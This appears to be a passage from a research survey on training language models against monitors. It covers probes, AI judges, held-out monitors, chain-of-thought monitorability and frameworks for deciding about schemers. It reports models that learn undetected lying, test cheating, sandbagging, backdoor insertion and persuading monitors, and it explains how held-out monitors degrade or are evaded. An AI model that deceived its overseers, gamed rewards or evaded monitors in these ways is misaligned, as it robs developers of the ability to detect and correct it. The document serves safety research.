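| Cundy and Gleave, on-policy | Original model, during labelling | On-policy | β = 0.1 by default | TPR 57% | Partial separation, but the old threshold missed nearly all lies |
| Cundy and Gleave, off-policy | Original model, during labelling | Off-policy | Strength made little difference | TPR 82% | 85% of replies were true, but their scores rose |
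| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Original model, during labelling | On-policy | KL divergence held near 0.15 | TPR 99% | Between 14% and 34% of replies were undetected lies |
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | On-policy | Not stated in the main text | AUROC 0.94 for judging claims | Reward probes chose equally well with the trained model's activations |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO with one probe | Original model, during labelling | Off-policy | β = 0.1 | AUROC 0.977 after training | Separation |
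| Wehner and Fritz, one probe in the loss | Model under training | Off-policy | None | AUROC 0.974 without the penalty | Most of the separation (AUROC 0.942) |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Text | On-policy | Not stated | F1 from 0.70 to 0.93 | Safety according to two other graders |
| Wong and colleagues, basic monitors | Model under training (probe) or text (judge) | On-policy | Yes | At least as accurate as some simulated monitors that worked better | Little, as most runs still learned to cheat |

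Comparisons within a single study are the most informative because fewer things differ between the models. Cundy and Gleave's on-policy and off-policy models learned from the same labelled pairs, so the difference in lying comes from the training method. Their results for the KL penalty and the detector's true positive rate are similarly clear, at least for one dataset and one family of models. Wong and colleagues' experiments with simulated monitors show that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters as well as their number.

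It is harder to explain why Goodfire's probes kept working when others did not. Reading from a frozen copy of the model may have helped, but it can't be the only reason. Cundy and Gleave also read their detector from the original model, and one of their models still lied in 93% of replies. Conversely, Wehner and Fritz read a probe from the model under training, and the probe's AUROC fell only slightly, though their training was off-policy and barely changed toxicity.

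Another possible explanation is that something else in training rewarded the bad behaviour in some studies but not in others. Cundy and Gleave's cheap labellers preferred lies, and Wong and colleagues' loopholes let models earn reward by cheating. Goodfire's reward didn't favour false claims as such, and Wehner and Fritz's preference labels gave toxic replies no advantage. A model gains much more by evading a monitor when the behaviour the monitor detects is otherwise rewarded. But these studies also differ in their tasks, models and amount of training, and none trained against the same monitor with and without such a reward.

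The studies also provide little evidence about how today's strongest models would respond. Apart from those in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, all the trained models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. Cundy and Gleave warn that developers of reasoning models have been using increasingly weak KL penalties, which would remove one of the main protections in their experiment.

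## Measurements kept out of training

A developer can train on one monitor and keep another out of the reward to check the result. Some of the experiments above did this. The Qwen developers, for example, rewarded a model with their own harm classifier but graded it with two other models. A held-out measurement is useful only if its scores still mean the same thing while the model trains on something else. In 2026, researchers began to test whether they do.

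### Choosing among finished models

Developers can keep a measurement out of training and still act on it. Suppose a developer trains ten models, scores them all, and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the model's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest score averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18.

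Quality and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of the winner's measured lead. The winner is 1.09 better than the average model, and the other 1.09 is measurement error. With a perfect measurement, the winner would have been 1.54 better than the average model.

With 1,000 models, the highest draw averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 4.58, of which 2.29 is real. The real improvement has roughly doubled along with the luck.

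Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Measuring the winner a second time removes the exaggeration if the two measurements' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of it carries over to the second measurement.

| Models compared | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Second measurement, independent errors | Second measurement, errors correlated at 0.5 |
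|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.44 |

A developer can also use a held-out measurement to decide whether to release a model. Suppose 95% of good models pass a test and 5% of bad ones do. If half of all training runs produce a good model, then 95% of the models that pass are good, however many runs it takes to get one. But if the training method produces only bad models, a developer who keeps trying will eventually release one. After 14 runs, the chance that at least one bad model has passed is 51%.

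Training on the score optimizes it far more strongly than using it to choose among the 1,000 models. Those models exist before anyone looks at their scores, so the developer can only pick among errors that arose by chance. If scores are normally distributed, only about one model in a billion would score at least six standard deviations above the average. In training, each score changes the model that writes the next outputs, so the model can reach such scores in small steps. Choosing one of the 1,000 models uses at most ten bits of information from the score. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, each training run used more than 100,000 outputs, 256 at each of 400 steps.

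A held-out score is only partly kept out of training if the developer looks at it, changes the training method and tries again, because the developer is then slowly training on the score by hand.

### Training on one monitor while watching the others

In July 2026, researchers at Aether Research tested whether held-out monitors stay reliable. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on programming problems where it could pass the only test that counted without solving the problem. In runs where the model stayed honest, it passed at most about 60% of the time, so it could score higher by cheating.

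The researchers used six monitors. Four were AI judges that rated how suspicious the model's answers were. The weak judge was Claude Haiku 3, which had an AUROC of 0.9 on example cheats, and the strong one was DeepSeek-chat, with an AUROC of 0.99. Each came in two versions, one that read only the answer and one that also read the model's reasoning. The other two were probes, one fitted on cheating at these same problems and the other on deception more broadly. The probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, as Goodfire's reward probes did.

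At most one monitor counted towards the reward in each run, and the researchers only watched the others. The reward was 1 for passing the test, minus λ times the monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. λ was 1 in most runs, but in some it was 0.5 or rose gradually from 0.

They measured separation with d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average scores of bad and good outputs in standard deviations:

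d′ = (mean score of bad outputs − mean score of good outputs) / standard deviation.

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. A d′ of 0 therefore means an AUROC of 0.5. Changes in very good monitors show up more clearly in d′ than in the AUROC. A fall in d′ from 4 to 3 lowers the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.983.

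Most monitors got slightly worse even when none was in the reward, probably because the model's answers changed as it cheated more. After the researchers subtracted this effect, training against one monitor could still damage a quite different kind. Training against the weak judges made the probes worse at separating cheating from honest work. Training against a probe made all the judges worse, perhaps affecting them more than the other probe, though the uncertainty was large.

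The strong judge gave much better results. The model rarely fooled it, and training against it tended to leave the other monitors better at separating cheating from honest work than they would have been otherwise. The size of the penalty helps explain why the model rarely fooled the judge. At λ = 1, a cheat that the judge scores at 0.9 earns only 0.1, while honest attempts can earn an average of about 0.6 if the judge gives them scores near 0. At λ = 0.5, the same cheat earns 0.55, which is more than honest attempts earn early in training. The model explored cheating against the strong judge only when the penalty was very low.

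When the strong judge's scores for cheating fell, the other monitors' scores tended to fall at least as much. This suggests that a model able to fool the best monitor would fool the rest too. But few cheats lowered the strong judge's score, and many of those lowered it only from 1 to 0.9, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way from small changes.

In one run, a held-out monitor became much worse at detecting cheating. The researchers trained the model against the weak judge that read both reasoning and answers. The strong judge that read the same text was not used in training, yet its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. If its scores were normally distributed, a threshold with 5% false alarms would have caught about 98% of cheats before training and about 35% afterwards.

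The strong judge still rated the cheats as suspicious, but it lost accuracy because it now rated honest answers as suspicious too. The model had come to write in much the same way whether or not it was cheating. A developer who tracked only the scores of known cheats would have missed this. The probes failed completely, giving high scores to everything.

### What a new threshold recovers

Across the runs, different monitors' scores for cheating tended to fall together, but their d′ values were less closely linked. The researchers tentatively concluded that held-out monitors are more likely to be evaded than degraded.

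One plausible reason is that a cheat has to become only somewhat less suspicious to score below a fixed threshold, while the monitor keeps some ability to tell cheats from honest work until the two look alike. Suppose honest answers score 0.1 on average and cheats score 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold of 0.45 catches 95% of cheats with 1% false alarms. If training lowers the average cheat's score to 0.4, the same threshold catches only 37%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.29 raises this to 76%, but also flags 10% of honest answers.

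A new threshold can therefore use only the separation that is left. In this example d′ has fallen from 4 to 2, so no threshold can restore the original combination of 95% and 1%. In the run where honest answers began to look suspicious, the main problem was lost separation, and a new threshold would have helped much less.

Setting a new threshold requires labeling the trained model's cheating independently of the monitors. The experimenters could do this, but a developer worried about subtle deception may not be able to. Without labels, the developer could still have people review the 1% of outputs that the monitor scores highest, which works as long as the monitor keeps ranking bad outputs near the top.

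Held-out monitors in the Aether experiment usually degraded gradually, so checking them several times during training gives the developer a better chance of noticing the decline. But every check also tempts the developer to adjust the training until the numbers look good, and a measurement used that way is no longer held out.

The experiment covered one starting model in one environment, with a few dozen runs, so the individual figures could easily change in another setting. Most of the comparisons included only runs where the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. The researchers couldn't have predicted beforehand whether training on a probe would help or harm the judges, and they still can't explain some of the differences between monitors. They advise relying on a held-out monitor only when there is a specific reason to believe it will still work after training. They add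 that training on AI judges and evaluating with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine.

Wong and colleagues found a similar spillover between judges with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. In three runs, the judge in the reward lost 43% of its accuracy, while three judges from other developers, which had played no part in training, lost 30%, 33% and 34%. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 48% for the 30% loss, and the researchers suspect that stronger judges or better instructions might have preserved accuracy. Still, the judges' errors were correlated, as in the last column of the selection table, which suggests that a developer can't count on three outside judges to provide three independent checks.

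### Reasoning as a held-out measurement

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses this reasoning to detect misbehaviour and tries to avoid training directly on its content. The reasoning is therefore held-out evidence, though training on answers may change it indirectly.

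Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from evidence like this. Guan and colleagues measure it as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where the TNR (true negative rate) is the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. Reasoning can score badly because it omits what matters or because the monitor can't understand it. It doesn't have to record every step, however. A model may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, and a monitor that knows this can still follow.

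OpenAI's tests are of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can find the solution in the reasoning.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can detect a behaviour that the final result reveals, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

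The last kind is the most relevant to safety, but it depends on correct labels. One supposedly impossible task required a program of at most 96 characters, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid one in 93. A test that treats every success as cheating would mislabel this honest solution and penalize a monitor that correctly let it pass.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at its current scale doesn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. This doesn't contradict the Aether result, which concerns a different kind of training. OpenAI studied ordinary reinforcement learning, with no monitor of the reasoning in the reward. The closest comparison is Aether's runs without a monitor in the reward, where most monitors got only slightly worse.

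One of OpenAI's tests did seem to show a decline late in training. It measured how well a monitor detected sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than one can. For each problem, the researchers collected 30 answers with an intervention meant to cause sandbagging and 30 without it. They kept every problem where the behaviour was more common with the intervention. But if the intervention has no effect, chance will produce such a difference about half the time. As the real effect faded during training, more of the problems they kept showed only chance differences, and the monitor scored badly for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

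A stricter cut-off on the same answers would have brought back the winner's curse, because the problems that passed would be the ones with lucky samples. Guan and colleagues therefore use 60% of the answers to decide whether the intervention had a clear effect on a problem, and the other 40% to calculate the score. Fewer than 10% of the problems qualify from about step 600 onwards, so the researchers no longer report a score for those steps. The correction removes the apparent decline, but the test can no longer measure monitorability in the later part of training.

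The filter also makes models harder to compare. An intervention that affects one model may not affect another, so two models' scores on the same test can be based on different problems.

### Later evidence on reasoning

Some early results from 2026 were encouraging. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracked g-mean² while two models were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. It reported improvements without any reward for monitorability. In March, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with further training after the initial stage.

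OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), is less reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It also found that models with lower perplexity, and some with different architectures, can do more without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call both measurements imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

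This makes it unsafe to assume that the earlier result will hold for later models, though it doesn't overturn that result, which came from particular training runs and a more direct measure of monitorability. Released models already show signs of change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

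The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, sees a similar trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. These results come from finished models, so they can't show how much of the change is due to reinforcement learning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Keeping a test out of training doesn't solve this problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

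Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training a model only on how safe its answers look can also make its reasoning look safer without making it any safer.

Developers might be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. The quantity they use is mutual information, the average of

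ln P(answer | prompt, reasoning) − ln P(answer | prompt).

The measure is zero if the reasoning adds no information about the answer beyond what is in the prompt, and it requires neither labels nor a monitor. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor, monitors and probes not used in the reward became better at predicting unsafe answers.

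## Whether to train on a monitor: the arguments

When a monitor catches a model misbehaving, the developer has to decide whether to train on what the monitor found. Experiments haven't settled this question, because training on monitors has produced both honest models and evasive ones. Researchers disagree sharply, and much of their disagreement is about what a developer can still check after such training.

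### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the best-known answer in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). He would let developers train on a model's final outputs, but never on its reasoning, its activations, or any tool for reading either. Steven Byrnes quotes this rule in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), next to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

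The argument has three premises:

1. Training against a detector rewards misbehaviour that the detector misses, as well as good behaviour.
2. After that training, the detector can't show which of the two the developer got.
3. A detector is worth more as a test than as a training signal.

If all three are true, developers should keep their detectors out of training.

The argument against training on a monitor is strongest when it grants that such training usually helps. Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad model, and a detector catches 90% of the bad models and passes every good one. A model that passes has a 9% chance of being bad. Now suppose that training on the detector cuts the share of bad models from 50% to 20%, but all the remaining bad models learn to pass. A model that passes now has a 20% chance of being bad. The average model has improved, but a model that passes is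 less trustworthy than before, and the developer gets no warning about any of the bad ones.

Watching what a model does may not reveal whether it is scheming, which means hiding aims its developer doesn't share. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn points out that a scheming model can produce the same outcomes as an honest one.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the numbers, though. If the new training method had cut the share of bad models to 5%, the developer would have been better off using it with a useless detector than using the old method with a working one.

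### Reward models are detectors too

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes at length from a post by Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the experiments with simulated monitors. Nanda objects that all alignment training rewards whatever its measurements miss, because every method optimizes some stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on activations.

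The usual reward model is built like a probe, in that its score is a weighted sum of a language model's final activations. Byrnes also accepts that there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with an extra output. But a reward model is normally a separate network, so although the policy can write text that the reward model scores too highly, it can't change how the reward model processes that text. A probe on the policy's own activations lacks this protection unless the developer reads the activations from a frozen copy, as Goodfire did.

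John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Wentworth considers training on human approval a terrible alignment technique because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. Wentworth would rather understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the right aim into it directly. This position is consistent, but it would rule out a standard part of training today's assistants, and nobody yet knows how to carry out Wentworth's alternative.

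In a reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen defends the ban on different grounds. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and then its activations. But if the developer trains on activations and then sees no more bad behaviour, the training may have taught the model to hide it in the activations, and the developer has no other check left.

Nanda answers that "internals" covers many tools, so if training breaks simple probes, more complex ones may still work. Nanda also thinks there is little to lose so far, because researchers haven't shown that reading activations does anything important apart from catching misuse.

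The first premise is therefore true, but it also applies to ordinary reward models, so it can't by itself justify a rule against training on a detector. The main argument against training on a monitor is that developers lose it as a test, so the argument is strongest for monitors they rely on and can't replace.

### How hard the detector is to fool

Training also hides more misbehaviour when fooling the detector is easier than behaving well. In its study that penalized reasoning for revealing plans to cheat, OpenAI gave the monitor the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions, to isolate the effect on reasoning. Josh Levy pointed out in a comment that this made hiding the plan the easiest option, because the model could leave out the incriminating sentences and cheat as before. If the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than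 hiding the cheating.

Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, offer a way to predict the effect before training. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning, and ask whether the two are aligned, orthogonal (unrelated) or in conflict. Suppose a model earns reward for passing tests, and cheating is the easiest way to pass. A penalty for reasoning that mentions cheating then conflicts with the reward for passing, because the model gains by planning a cheat and loses by writing the plan down. A reward for clear prose is probably close to orthogonal. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to monitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly advises developers not to mix rewards for the process with rewards for the outcome, though he considers either tolerable alone.

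Using several monitors at once can also make evasion harder. Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip backdoors into code. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used the reasoning to persuade it that the backdoor was harmless. When the researchers used both monitors together, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed. This is encouraging but weak evidence about today's models, which are much better at finding evasions than a model from early 2025.

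These arguments don't refute the claim that training against a monitor rewards misbehaviour that the monitor misses. So before training starts, a developer needs a specific reason to think that good behaviour is the easier way to satisfy the monitor. The monitor's results can't confirm this afterwards.

### Reading a score the policy can't change

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that training today's language models directly on interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless the tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought. But Byrnes thinks the human brain does something similar without the most obvious failure. People feel bad when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must respond to beliefs.

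In Byrnes's simplified model, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs to better predict sensory input. It scores thoughts and plans using desires, which change in response to reward. The unpleasant belief about the friend affects the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the belief, so it creates no direct pressure to believe the friend is fine.

Byrnes later added a footnote conceding that this leaves a problem. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. Reward won't create the second plan, but will make it more common if the system happens to try it. Partial versions of that plan could also earn some reward and lead the system to it step by step.

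Ordinary reinforcement learning on language models has the same partial protection. In its basic form, it changes the policy in the direction

E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)],

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the policy that would most increase the probability of output y. A probe's score enters only through the reward r, as a weight on outputs that the policy has already produced. Nothing in the formula tells the model how to write the same text with more innocent activations. Putting the probe in the loss, as Wehner and Fritz did in their second experiment, removes this protection. But even with it, reinforcement learning still favours any missed lie that the policy happens to tell, which is Byrnes's second deceptive plan.

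One commenter suggested bringing language models closer to Byrnes's picture by applying the probe's reward only to the parameters that hold desires, but admitted that such parameters may not exist. Another doubted that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. Byrnes thinks that people often find ways around their own compassion, and he presents the idea as a research direction that isn't obviously doomed, not as a solution.

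### Spending some detectors and keeping others

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends collecting detectors with different blind spots, training on some of them, and holding the others back. Training may ruin the detectors it uses, but under this plan the developer would still have the others to test with.

The plan works only if the detectors don't tend to miss the same bad outputs. Suppose a held-out monitor catches 90% of all bad outputs, but only 40% of those that the training monitor misses. If training leaves only bad outputs that the training monitor misses, the held-out monitor will catch only 40% of them, even though nobody trained against it. The spillover in Aether Research's experiments suggests that developers can't assume two monitors will fail independently just because they read different things.

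Nanda thinks a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one to the finished model. Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred steps, which would probably suppress the bad behaviour better but would also select for a model that no probe can read.

### A framework for deciding

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sets out what a developer would need to know. In its simplified setup, a training run produces an aligned model with probability P_A, a weak schemer with probability P_W, or a strong schemer with probability P_S. The monitor catches weak schemers at least some of the time, but strong schemers evade it.

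Training against the monitor eliminates the weak schemers. If it does nothing else, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers stays the same, and both become more likely. The hope is that training also makes models more honest in general. The framework therefore defines R as the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. After training, the probability of a strong schemer is

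P_S / (P_S + R · P_A).

This is no higher than the original P_S exactly when

R ≥ 1 + P_W / P_A.

Suppose the developer has many comparable versions of a model, such as rejected release candidates, and the monitor identifies 60% of them as schemers. The developer assumes another 10% are strong schemers, which leaves 30% aligned. R must then be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

| | Aligned | Weak schemer | Strong schemer |
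|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the monitor | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Training, R = 0.5 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Training, R = 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Training, R = 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Training, R = 10 | 97% | 0% | 3% |

The author sees little evidence that real training would reach R = 3 and so would not train in this case.

By this formula, the case for training weakens as the monitor catches more models. If it caught only 5% of them and 85% were aligned, an R of about 1.06 would be enough to justify training. More examples of bad behaviour may make training more effective if they all come from one version of the model. But if many separate versions scheme detectably, some will probably become strong schemers under pressure.

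The main objection is that nobody can estimate all of these quantities. The monitor gives an estimate of P_W, but P_S is a guess, because strong schemers are by definition the ones it misses. If they made up 30% of models instead of 10%, only 10% would be aligned and R would have to be 7. To estimate R, the author suggests building monitors that seem independent, training against some and testing with the others, but admits the result might not hold in situations nobody measured. A commenter replies that developers don't yet have enough independent monitors for this. The commenter also expects companies to declare success whether or not they have achieved it, and such claims are harder to dispute once training has ruined the most obvious measurement. Another commenter adds that researchers can't deliberately build strong schemers to practise on, because they couldn't tell whether they had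 succeeded.

The author concedes that the framework mostly replaces a guess about whether to train with a guess about how well training will generalize, but considers this progress. The framework is at least useful for rejecting bad plans. If a developer's monitor catches most versions of a model, the developer would have to believe that R is very large to justify training on it, and the experiments so far don't support that.

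### Training on cases, or starting again

A developer can also use a monitor to find examples without rewarding the model for a low score. In the comments, the framework's author defends training on such examples when the misbehaviour is common and does little harm each time, such as deliberate underperformance. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a more targeted version. An AI judge describes the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, the developer turns the descriptions into principles, and the model learns to reason about and follow them. Broad principles are meant to also discourage versions of the misbehaviour that the judge would miss. A developer might instead repair the task that allowed the cheating, or drop the flagged outputs from training. But the labelling experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that using a detector indirectly can still reward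 the misbehaviour it misses.

Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a more ambitious approach. Researchers would use interpretability to predict what each training example will teach the model, then intervene to change what it learns. This would avoid rewarding the model for looking safe, but it would protect only against changes researchers can interpret.

Matt MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), recommends discarding any model that fails and training a new one by a different method. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce aligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. Training on the test will probably teach the misaligned models to pass, so about 10% of the models that pass will be aligned. If the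 developer instead tries ideas at random until a model passes, the chance that it is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who asks strangers to translate a sentence will probably find one, but if they advertise the sentence on a poster and offer a prize, they will find a person who looked up the translation.

The benefit nearly disappears with worse numbers. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, MacDermott calculates a 2% chance that a passing model is aligned. A commenter objects that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. On average, 10% of ideas still work, but a developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes gets an aligned one only 18% of the time.

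Restarting also selects for misaligned models that pass. In MacDermott's example, the first model has a 9% chance of being misaligned and passing the test, while the model the developer finally accepts has a 50% chance of being misaligned. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* notes that independent restarts act as a pure filter, which corresponds to R = 1. Restarting is still better than training on a test that models can easily fool, but repeated failures should count as evidence against the whole approach.

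*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* would allow training on interpretability tools if the company evaluates the version from before that training and makes it as available to the public as the new one. The new version would earn no more trust than the old one. The post's main concern is repeated cycles in which ordinary training produces new bad behaviours and training against the detector removes only those it detects. Evaluating the old version avoids crediting the new one with a score it was trained to get, but can't reveal problems that appeared later.

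### Facts and tolerance for risk

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure whether two monitors fail together, whether a new probe works after a model has been trained against a fixed one, and how often a policy finds a detector's blind spots. Nanda mainly argues that researchers should do this work, which is compatible with keeping these training methods out of the most capable models for now.

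Nanda and Schoen also disagree about the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour, and thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. Nanda worries more that a taboo based on untested assumptions will stop promising research. They could agree on what every experiment showed and still disagree about which mistake would be worse.

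*Should you train against the monitor?* gives about a 35% chance that a developer with only one model to deploy should train it against the monitor, and calls this "not a robust opinion at all". Its author thinks the answer depends on how much safety comes from the model being aligned and how much from people being able to monitor it. Monitoring will protect developers less as they hand more decisions to AI, and the author would then gradually start training against the monitor. The scheming framework makes a similar exception for a developer who is about to hand everything over to AI, because even a weak schemer could then be catastrophic.

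The framework's rule otherwise counts only strong schemers. In its worked example with R = 1, training raises their share from 10% to 25% but cuts the total share of schemers, weak and strong, from 70% to 25%. If releasing a weak schemer is more than a quarter as dangerous as releasing a strong one, this training reduces the total danger even though it fails the rule.

The danger from weak schemers depends partly on what the developer does after catching one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* accepts training away careless work and cheating, but argues that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it. If a developer follows this advice, the schemers that the monitor catches do little harm, and training against the monitor would turn some of them into models that it can't catch. If a developer would release the model anyway, training against the monitor could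 be the safer choice.
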